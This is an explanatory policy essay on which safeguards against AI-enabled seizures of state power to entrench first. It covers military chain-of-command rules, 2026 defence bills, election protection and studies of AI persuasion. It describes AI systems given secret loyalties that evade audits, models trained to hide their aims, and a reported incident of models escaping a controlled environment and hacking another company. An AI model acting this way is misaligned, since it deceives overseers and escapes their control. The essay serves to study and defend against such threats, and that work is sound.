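# Which Safeguards Against AI-Enabled Power Seizure to Entrench First

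## What an AI-enabled power seizure is, and what it means to entrench a safeguard

An AI-enabled power seizure is the use of AI by one person or a small group to take control of a state illegitimately. It can be a coup, in which the plotters remove the government by force or the threat of force. Someone who already holds high office can also seize power by dismantling the courts, legislature or elections that limit their power, which political scientists call backsliding when it happens step by step. Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed a range of safeguards against both. Legislators are unlikely to pass all of them at once, so it matters which one a country entrenches, or makes hard to repeal, first.

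Much of the vocabulary comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They were writing about AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, with systems running in very large numbers and outperforming the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and persuasion. They thought heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI companies were the most likely to attempt a power seizure. Later estimates by nonplus in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) put most of the risk on routes that involve a head of government.

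The term excludes AI systems that take power for themselves, as well as a slow loss of influence that nobody planned, which is the subject of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A company that grows enormously rich by selling AI has not seized power either, though the money might help it do so. Other cases are harder to classify. Hadshar has since argued in an interview that power could concentrate with no coup and no dramatic end to democracy, because checks that evolved to work at human speed may not hold against a huge, fast AI workforce. The term applies if an officeholder deliberately uses such a workforce to get around those checks, but not if elections simply matter a little less each year, which a law against coups would do little to prevent.

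### Why seizing power has taken so many people

Even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, ministries need officials to carry out orders, and the economy that pays for both needs workers. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

Even coups carried out by a few soldiers have needed the cooperation of thousands of people who might have chosen otherwise, because standing aside is a form of cooperation. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both groups succeeded because the rest of the army stayed out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion about what was happening, or a belief that the coup was already over.

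Refusal does not always stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried the order out. The refusals made the order public and politically damaging, and the outcry helped bring on the impeachment proceedings. Much of the time, refusal checks power by making orders harder to carry out, which is possible only when those orders depend on people.

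Advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a power seizure has required. If autonomous weapons do the work of soldiers, AI systems do the work of officials, and all of them obey one person, no soldier or official is left to refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues point out that this effect continues after the takeover. General strikes and threats of defection by the ruler's allies lose their force when the ruler can replace the people involved. Kulveit and colleagues make the more general point that states and economies have served human interests because they needed human participation, and that this reason weakens as the need does. A usurper also wouldn't have to wait for full automation, because if a few loyal battalions have been enough in the past, a partly automated army could be enough in the future.

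Automation alone does not lead to any of this. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a better check than a frightened conscript. The danger depends on who decides whom the systems obey and what they refuse to do, and on whether anyone else can see those decisions.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues trace the added danger to three things, and each removes the need for cooperation in its own way.

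*Singular loyalty* means an AI workforce that answers openly to an institution's leader. In their military example, tension rises between two powers and the army hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which prevails when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if no one is plotting anything when the army buys the robots. The leader has a legitimate claim to obedience, "follow the law" is hard to specify for a constitutional crisis in which the authorities disagree about what the law is, and the emergency leaves less time for scrutiny.

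A *secret loyalty* is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI system to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing it to the system's users or overseers. A secretly loyal system would pursue those interests flexibly, as a human spy does, whereas a simple backdoor triggers a fixed behaviour on a few rare inputs. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems, and tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successor, and some years later the descendants are running military equipment. By early 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims in laboratory demonstrations, but Davidson and colleagues judged the deception of that time basic and easy to discover. Putting a real secret loyalty into a prominent model would also have taken a lot of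 technical work by employees who might have noticed and talked. Automating the research removes those employees, much as automating an army removes soldiers who might refuse orders.

*Exclusive access* means that one person or small group can use AI capabilities far stronger than anyone else's. For example, a government might centralise AI development on security grounds and reserve the strongest hacking systems for the president and a few officials. When the legislature resists him, the president uses them to break into the army's AI systems, disables some and imposes martial law with the rest. Such access is valuable partly because AI could do the work of so many people. Davidson and colleagues took an estimate that the largest AI company would command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030 and divided it by estimates for a human brain, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used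 its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. Even the low end would match the staff of a large ministry, working around the clock.

As of June 2026, no company had that kind of lead over the others. Cotra, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. That is somewhat reassuring about gaps between companies, but much less so about gaps within them, where a handful of executives may decide who uses the strongest model and how much computing power each team gets.

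The three also reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access could get superb advice on installing loyal systems in the army, and an executive with exclusive access could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

Davidson and colleagues propose three classes of mitigation. The first is rules on legitimate use, which developers and governments can write into contracts, laws and model specs (documents that state how a developer's AI systems should behave, and which the developer trains them to follow). The second is technical enforcement, which includes training models to refuse requests that break the rules, logging what people ask models to do, security that holds even against senior executives, and alignment audits, which are investigations into whether a model has hidden objectives. The third is spreading power more widely, by making developers disclose what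 their systems can do and by giving legislators, auditors and others access to strong AI of their own.

### The ladder of entrenchment

To entrench a safeguard is to adopt it in a form much harder to remove than an ordinary policy. Davidson and colleagues note briefly that laws are hard to establish and hard to remove, while company policies are easier on both counts. The entries below fill in the steps from company policy to law in the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

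| Rung | Who must agree to adopt the rule | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer's leadership | The same leadership, at any time |
| Contract | The developer and its customer | Both together, or either by declining to renew |
| Regulation | An agency with authority under existing law | The agency, usually after public notice and reasons; Congress; sometimes a court |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The same |
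| Constitutional amendment | Normally two-thirds of each house and three-quarters of the states | The same |
| Treaty | The governments that join, and in the US two-thirds of the Senate | Any member, for itself, by withdrawing |

The same rule can be entrenched to different degrees at different times. American presidents kept to two terms by custom from George Washington until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, and the limit was added to the Constitution in 1951.

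Most of the activity on AI safeguards is at the bottom rung. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a model spec used directly in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, highlights a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. This is about as direct as a safeguard against coups can be in a model's rules of conduct, but it is a weak restraint on the company. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for aligning the model that neither binds Anthropic nor creates legal liability. A Lawfare article contrasts it with an ordinary constitution, which limits the ruler to protect the ruled.

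Davidson and colleagues thought contracts looked sturdier, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The US Department of Defense tested that in February 2026, when it sought unrestricted use of Anthropic's models and Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Ford reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (2026) that officials threatened to compel the company under Cold War-era legislation. The department rejected the limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a sign that the department was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards at all. A government may be unable to change a contract on its own, but it can still pressure the company that signed it.

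Regulation raises a similar worry. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons is an internal rule of roughly this type, and the department that wrote it can revise it. A statute is the least entrenched safeguard that a president ordinarily needs someone else's vote to change. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal from a legal research institute, makes good use of this requirement. Congress would ban specified government uses of AI by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed plan, and the ban would stand unless Congress passed ordinary legislation allowing that one deployment.

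Progress on the top rung is slow. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes UN talks on autonomous weapons that had run for about a decade, with a further session on draft language due in March 2026. Treaties also fit the top rung imperfectly, since presidents have withdrawn the United States from several without a Senate vote.

How high a rule sits matters less than whether the person it is meant to restrain can remove it. The executive best placed to insert a secret loyalty also controls the company policy against doing so, and people the president appoints control a Pentagon directive. Still, the company policy might help restrain a general, and the directive might help restrain a company.

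### Five candidates and five tests

Five safeguards have a serious claim to go first.

- Protecting the military chain of command would mean that no single person could direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, because orders would have to pass through several people able to refuse them.
- Protecting elections would keep government AI out of partisan work and keep the running of the vote away from the incumbent.
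- A ban on secret loyalties would make it unlawful to build one into an AI system, or to order someone else to.
- Access rights for auditors would let independent investigators examine a model's internal workings, training data and records whether or not the developer liked it.
- Limits on exclusive control of frontier compute, the large stocks of chips that train the strongest models and run many copies of them, would address a market in which, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

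The safeguards' advocates disagree partly because they weigh different things. One is coverage, meaning how many routes a safeguard closes. A route is a distinct way of seizing power, defined by who does it and what they must overcome. When Davidson and colleagues matched their own proposed rules to routes, they found that training AI systems to follow the law bears on every route they consider, while buying military AI from several suppliers helps mainly against secret loyalties.

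It also matters whether anyone can tell that someone has broken the rule. The whole country can see a president cancel an election, but an AI system with a secret loyalty may show no outward sign of it until the system acts on it.

Whether a legislature can adopt the safeguard now depends both on votes and on whether anyone knows what the law should say. Davidson and colleagues admit they are significantly uncertain about which specific rules would work best, and a drafter cannot easily specify the command structure of an army that does not yet exist. The fourth test, difficulty of removal, depends on the safeguard's place on the ladder and on who has the power to remove it.

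The fifth is how much harm the rule would do if it proved wrong, and it conflicts directly with the fourth. In the statement defending its two limits, Anthropic granted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. If they do, a constitutional ban on them would do serious harm in wartime. Rules on compute raise the same difficulty, since a single centralised project might ease the race between developers and make models harder to steal, even though it would also make a coup easier. Rules that do such harm are also easier to get rid of, because they give a leader a respectable reason to scrap them.

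Order matters partly because legislators have limited time, and their attention tends to follow events. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), two members of Congress introduced that bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems. The bill dealt with shutting AI systems down, the problem the incident had raised. A power seizure may offer no such prompt, since a successful one could leave no independent legislature to respond. Davidson and colleagues argue that while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people should want protection against whichever rival gets there first. This is a reason to act early, and it weakens once one of them can see that he will be the one to get there first.

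Some safeguards also make others enforceable. A ban on secret loyalties does little unless auditors can look for them. Auditors may fail to find them if the developer's AI is far stronger than theirs, which is a reason to start with compute. A court order to open the developer's records depends on whether officials, and ultimately armed forces, are willing to back the court.

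## The case for protecting the military chain of command first

The argument for starting with the armed forces is that elections, audits and court orders all ultimately depend on them. If a president sends troops to stop any of these, whether he succeeds depends on whether the troops obey.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused or stalled, and enough legislators got into the chamber to vote to end martial law within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An election could not have helped that night, and a court would have struggled to rule in time. If Yoon had sent armed robots that accepted his orders, the legislators might not have reached the chamber.

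American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and can punish them for carrying out plainly illegal ones. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent constraints unless someone builds them in. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines these weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Davidson and colleagues consider the risk of a coup especially high if armed forces deploy fully autonomous AI.

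Few rules currently bind the Pentagon's use of AI. Autonomous weapons come under its own Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive also leaves a large gap because it does not cover AI that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Some months earlier, the department had begun requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

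It is also cheaper to settle who can command these weapons before an army buys thousands of them than to refit them afterwards.

### Rules that would make a plotter need other people

One proposal would spread command of autonomous weapons across the officers who already command soldiers. Each battalion commander would get a share of the machines and the codes that control them. A general could give orders to the commander but not directly to the machines. Forethought suggests a limit on how much autonomous force any one human can command, which would have much the same effect.

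Suppose an army has 10,000 armed drones and no officer may control more than 100. A general who wants 2,000 of them needs 20 officers. If each officer he approaches has a one-in-ten chance of refusing and reporting him, and they all decide independently, his chance of recruiting 20 without exposure is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If one officer ran all the drones from a single console, his chance would be 90 per cent. Real officers do not decide independently, and a plotter would start with his friends, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The limit also does not prevent an army from standing aside, as those of Dahomey and Ghana did, so the other 80 officers may wait to see who wins.

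Under a multiple-approval rule, anyone who wanted to move more than a set number of armed machines, or to use them domestically, would need several people to sign the order cryptographically. The machines would not operate without those signatures. American missile crews already follow a similar rule, under which one officer cannot launch alone. This protects against a rogue crew but not a rogue president, because the president has sole authority to order a launch.

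The rule can restrain a president only if it requires the signature of at least one person he cannot dismiss, which is why a court should have a veto. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already rule on secret applications from the government. In an emergency, however, officials can begin surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A similar exception for military orders would be dangerous, because a coup could be over in a day. A judicial veto over military orders would also face a constitutional challenge, because the president is commander-in-chief. Congress probably has a stronger legal basis for limiting domestic deployments, since the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of troops as police.

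A ban on autonomous weapons firing on people inside the country is narrower and easier to explain. Forethought mentions geofencing as one technical means of enforcing it. With geofencing, the weapon would check its location and not arm itself within the country's borders. The ban would still let air defences shoot at missiles and drones. A plotter could defeat the location check by feeding the weapon a false position or installing new software, but would need technicians willing to do it.

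One proposal is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought lists several questions that its supporters have yet to answer, including which laws the systems should follow and how they should decide whether an action is likely to break one. Forethought's more modest version would require that government AI not help undermine the constitutional order.

Training alone is an unreliable safeguard. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. A constitutional crisis is likely to be one of those conditions. An order to protect a parliament and an order to besiege it might differ by only a few words, or only in who is telling the truth about the threat.

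Hard-coded off-switches are a last resort. A shutdown signal would stop armed machines, and no later order or software update could override it. Several people should have to agree before a large operation starts, but any one switch holder should be able to stop it. A foreign enemy could steal the shutdown code, or a plotter could use it to disable the units that oppose him. A switch that works only inside the country reduces the foreign threat. If it also halts every armed machine in the area at once, a plotter cannot use it to disable only the loyal units.

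### What the 2026 bills would require

By June 2026 senators had introduced several bills on military AI, hoping to get them into the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence policy bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them clause by clause. The right-hand column below shows what protection each bill would offer against a commander who is himself plotting to seize power, a question the sponsors mostly did not ask.

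| Bill | Main requirements | Use against a plotter in command |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed, RAIDA | Two risk tiers with matching human oversight; reviews before development and fielding; bans on AI nuclear launch decisions, warrantless domestic monitoring or targeting, and lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Operators can switch systems off, at least until the systems reach a reliability threshold |
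| Schiff, HALO Act | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements; operators who check outputs against US and international law | Commanders answer personally for illegal attacks, and operators can disable the weapon |
| Slotkin, AI Guardrails Act | Bans on AI nuclear launch, domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement | The surveillance ban helps; the defence secretary can waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances |
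| Gillibrand, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs; documentation, audits and notice to Congress | Congress learns about high-consequence systems, though sometimes late |
| Kelly, Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Training and design that help commanders and operators understand the weapon; records of targeting decisions | Investigators have evidence afterwards |

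The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA) requires a manual override until AI systems are about as reliable as manned ones, according to Coons and Reed's (2026) summary of the bill. This threshold makes sense for preventing accidents but is backwards for preventing a coup, because the most reliable weapons, which a plotter would most want, are the ones that could lose the override.

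The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the act on 10 June. According to Liang, the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows RAIDA and adds substantial portions of Kelly's bill. Section 1647 requires the Pentagon to ensure, when designing and using autonomous weapons and targeting AI, that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander or operator must be able to supervise the system, step in or stop it, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the setting it operates in. The section also puts the directive's review process into statute, requires realistic testing and creates a register of failures and near misses. Section 1653 requires the secretary of defence to write regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command.

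The committee adopted the same three prohibitions as Slotkin but, as Just Security notes, dropped her waiver. On domestic use, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang found this language less specific than the protections in the other Democratic bills.

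The House text leaves much more to the Pentagon. Section 1524 requires the department to update Directive 3000.09 and lists subjects to cover, including human responsibility, auditability and human intervention. But it also extends the directive to AI that materially influences decisions to use force, which would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified. Section 1502 sets up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 calls for doctrine on unmanned systems but specifies no safeguards beyond compliance with safety and legal requirements.

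Neither version is law yet, mainly because of the war with Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the defense policy bill on 14 July over objections to the war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step that would let Congress pass the act together with a stopgap spending bill before government funding runs out on 11 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the text of a deal might come out that weekend, and that it was unclear whether the president and House Republicans would accept limits on offensive operations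 against Iran. Until negotiators publish a text, nobody outside the talks can know whether the AI sections will follow the Senate or the House version.

### Whether a human decision-maker is enough

The sponsors of these bills worried mainly about weapons that kill the wrong people or slip out of human control. Requiring a human to decide helps with those problems, but it does nothing to stop a coup if that human is planning it.

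The nuclear clause is the clearest case. In its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act*, Senator Slotkin's office says the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". This keeps AI out of the decision and leaves one person in charge.

Section 1653 has a similar weakness. A chain of command carries orders down from the top, and the section does not set how many people must be in the chain. The secretary of defence, whom the president appoints, would write the details. Section 1647 refers to "a commander or operator", so one person could satisfy that requirement for a thousand drones.

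Human review also becomes less effective as decisions speed up. Just Security cites reports that the US military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. An operator approving targets at that rate has little time to question each one. In a coup, however, an operator would not need to study the target data to notice that he was attacking his own legislature. Requiring a second approval for the order to deploy would therefore do more good than requiring one for each shot.

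Some clauses would spread control among more people. Schiff's bill gives named commanders a personal reason to refuse, although a single officer could answer for a whole "class of engagements" and therefore a great deal of fighting. RAIDA exempts certain closely supervised weapons from some review requirements only if the Pentagon notifies Congress and Congress does not object, which gives people outside the executive branch a say. The Senate act would train personnel to question, override or disengage military AI. It also includes a proposal from Kelly and Tom Cotton to study whether soldiers are losing essential skills to AI, which matters because an army that can still fight without AI is harder for whoever controls the AI to intimidate.

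The prohibition on domestic monitoring and targeting is the most useful clause against a coup, because it takes a power away from everyone, including the president. But its wording may be too narrow. The bill's supporters present it chiefly as protection against surveillance, and a government lawyer could argue that it does not cover robots guarding a building.

However, the Senate act also permits a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. Common Dreams reports that lawmakers hope centralising oversight will speed up adoption. According to Liang, the new command would use the weapons in operations through other combatant commands, so existing commanders would keep a role. But a single headquarters would shape doctrine and joint training for all these systems, and if it also came to control their software, a plotter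 there could reach every machine at once.

None of the clauses that Just Security compares limits how much force one person may command, requires a second approval for a large deployment, or requires a weapon to refuse a human's order. The Senate text comes closest to the last of these because it requires systems to comply with rules that include international law and the law of armed conflict, but those rules mostly govern how to fight a war and give little guidance on who lawfully holds office.

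### An unlawful order, step by step

Suppose a president has lost an election, and Congress is due to certify the result the next morning. He orders 500 armed robots to surround the Capitol, pick out the legislators who support the winner, and keep them away, by force if they resist.

The Senate text allows the Pentagon to own the robots, which passed their reviews and tests long ago. The president gives the order to the secretary of defence, who passes it to a general, who passes it to twelve operators. There is a human at every step, as section 1653 requires. The general can watch the robots and stop them at any time, which meets much of section 1647. None of these requirements has slowed the president so far.

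The order breaks the ban on tracking and targeting people in the United States. The president's lawyers reply that he has invoked the Insurrection Act, which allows him to use troops at home against a rebellion, and that the ban only covers surveillance anyway. They may well be wrong, but the robots do not check whether an order is legal, and a court might not rule before morning.

The operators are the remaining check, and a valuable one, because they know exactly what the order means and can shut the robots down. But the secretary can replace anyone who refuses, as Nixon did in the Watergate affair. He needs only twelve willing people, or fewer if the software lets one operator run more robots. The robots' targeting records would help prosecutors later, but only if the coup failed.

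Under a multiple-approval rule, more than 50 armed autonomous systems could operate inside the country only if the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the general in charge of homeland defence and a judge from a standing panel all signed. The systems would check for the signatures before leaving the depot. If the secretary signed but the chairman refused, no more than 50 could operate.

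Suppose the president dismisses the chairman and names a replacement. If the replacement can sign immediately, the president can keep trying people until one complies, as Nixon did to get the Watergate special prosecutor fired. The rule therefore needs a delay, perhaps 30 days, before any new keyholder can sign. The general might still give in under pressure, but the robots cannot move without the signature of the judge, who has life tenure and whom the president cannot replace overnight.

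He could still get around the rule. He could issue ten orders for 50 robots each, unless the rule counts every machine active in the country. He could look for armed drones at a department the rule doesn't cover. The Senate text has the same gap because it regulates only the Department of Defense. Or he could send human soldiers and face the same problem Yoon did in Seoul. But because of the rule, at least one person outside the plot now knows what he tried to do.

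### Speed and deterrence

The military objection is that approvals take time that a war may not allow. ARI accepts that the case for autonomy is serious, since AI processes information at a speed and scale no human team can match. Coons and Reed warn that failing to keep up with China and Russia risks giving away a decisive military advantage. Requiring approvals could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knows that large operations need four signatures might try to strike before anyone can collect them, or to kill the people who sign. Forethought takes these drawbacks seriously, reasoning that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition.

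Coons and Reed answer that oversight makes confident adoption possible and does not slow it. Their argument is persuasive about testing, because commanders are unlikely to rely on weapons they distrust, but much less so about a rule whose whole purpose is to slow some orders.

A better answer is to limit the rules by place. A ban on autonomous weapons firing on people inside the United States would not restrict a fleet in the Pacific, or air defence at home against missiles and drones. A multiple-approval rule that applies only at home would leave commanders abroad free to act in seconds. At home, moving hundreds of ground robots into a city takes long enough for four people to read the order. An invasion by a foreign army would be a harder case, and the rule would need an exception for it. That exception should depend on something a president cannot declare alone, such as a vote of Congress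 or a ruling from the judge.

Spreading command across many officers might even help in wartime, because an enemy could not disable the whole force by destroying one headquarters. Off-switches and trained refusals are harder to defend on military grounds if they also work abroad. A stolen shutdown code could lose a battle, and a weapon that misclassifies a lawful order as illegal could get the soldiers beside it killed. Rules that apply only on home territory avoid most of that risk and still cover the place where a coup has to happen, so they are the military safeguards that most deserve to be entrenched first.

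These safeguards depend on the machines working as their buyers believe they do. In the example, the judge's refusal mattered only because the robots checked for her signature. If someone at the developer had secretly made the robots loyal to the president, they could pass every test of that check and still leave the depot on his order alone.

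## The case for protecting elections first

Congress can repeal almost any safeguard it passes. If it required four signatures before armed robots could operate inside the country, a later Congress loyal to the president could drop the requirement, and voters could only get it back by electing different people. The main argument for starting with elections is that as long as voters can still remove a bad government, they can repair the other safeguards that it damaged.

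An elected leader can also take power without breaking any rule about soldiers. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who brings all frontier AI under a new agency and keeps a huge AI workforce for himself. He uses it to write messages that win his party landslides, to watch the population, and to find grounds for taking opponents to court. He then orders a cyberattack and blames it on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone can resist. A rule that several officers must approve a deployment would not have slowed him, because he never needed to deploy soldiers.

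Election officials can refuse orders too. In January 2021, President Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to find 11,780 votes, one more than Trump's losing margin in the state. Raffensperger refused. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about leaders replacing electoral commission staff with loyal AI, because these commissions exist to check whoever is in power.

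### What is already illegal

Laws to protect elections from AI could cover four quite different kinds of conduct. American law already forbids much of it but leaves some large gaps.

| Threat | Already illegal in the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive synthetic media, such as a fake video of a candidate | Defamation; campaigns that fraudulently speak in an opponent's name; robocalls with AI voices, unless the recipient has agreed to them | No general federal ban on fake footage of an opponent, and courts have blocked several state laws |
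| Covert mass persuasion, such as chatbots posing as ordinary citizens | Foreign spending on US elections; paid advertising that hides its sponsor; in California, bots that hide what they are to influence a vote | In most states a domestic group can run thousands of fake citizens without buying a single ad |
| Attacks on voter rolls and vote counting | Breaking into election computers; submitting fraudulent registrations or ballots | Mostly weak security, which a new ban would not fix |
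| An incumbent's use of government AI for party advantage | Most federal employees may not use their official authority to affect an election | The president and vice president are exempt, and the law assumes that employees do the work |

A new ban would add the least protection for voter rolls and vote counting, because hacking an election computer is already a crime, whether a person or an AI system does it. Paper ballots that officials can recount by hand would probably help more.

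An incumbent who can change election rules by decree doesn't need to hack anything. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that tried to make states demand documentary proof of citizenship from voters and ignore mail ballots that arrived shortly after election day. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, a plaintiff in the cases against this order and a second one, reported that a court permanently blocked key parts of the first in June 2026 (*Attorney General Ellison wins court order striking down Trump executive order*, 2026). It also reported that a court stopped the government from applying parts of the second to the November election (*Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit against second Trump executive order on elections*, 2026). State officials could bring these cases because states run American elections and the president cannot dismiss state officials.

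### How far a chatbot can move voters

The fear of mass persuasion rests largely on experiments of people talking to chatbots. Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the work, says the conversations slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with the chatbot and had a larger effect on those who did not. Rand told Scientific American that the shift was a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which is small but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Experiments in Canada and Poland found larger shifts. Participants in all three countries knew the AI would try to persuade them.

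The chatbots seemed to persuade through factual claims rather than psychological tricks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of large British experiments, randomly varied the model, the persuasion strategy and whether the AI had personal data about the participant. Rand, also a senior author of that study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models persuade by making many such claims, which are not always accurate.

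Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

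When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore do best to reach voters shortly before they vote, or to keep talking to them.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked British adults, 14,779 in total, to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests AI may be more useful for getting supporters to the polls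 than for converting opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid participants in the experiments on expert persuaders and on petitions. Few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes unpaid. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, and the conversation changes the votes of 2% of them. That would switch one vote in a thousand from one candidate to the other and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points. A change of that size would have decided Florida in 2000, when 537 votes separated George W. Bush and Al Gore, but very few other elections.

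The danger is greater if only one side has the technology. When both parties can rent the same model, much of the effect should cancel out. A president with exclusive access to a far stronger model would face no such competition, and he could also use government records to decide which voters to contact and what to tell them. The companies that supply the models could also influence an election by choosing which positions their systems will argue for.

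### AI in the 2026 campaigns

The best-documented use of AI in the 2026 midterms was in political ads, and it was much cruder than a persuasive chatbot. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material. Most carried no disclosure, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that the vast majority came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described scenes with defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

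These figures measure how common the ads were, not how many votes they changed. The sum is also small next to the $10.8 billion in total political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for the cycle. And because campaigns and known political groups ran the ads, opponents could at least answer them.

A longer-term worry is that voters will stop believing real footage. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reports that experts raised this concern after a deepfake appeared in the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that dishonest people get from this doubt the liar's dividend. Someone plotting to seize power could use it to dismiss a genuine recording of his orders as a fake.

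One foreign campaign used AI more covertly. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives placed almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. It quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who studies influence operations, as saying that the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

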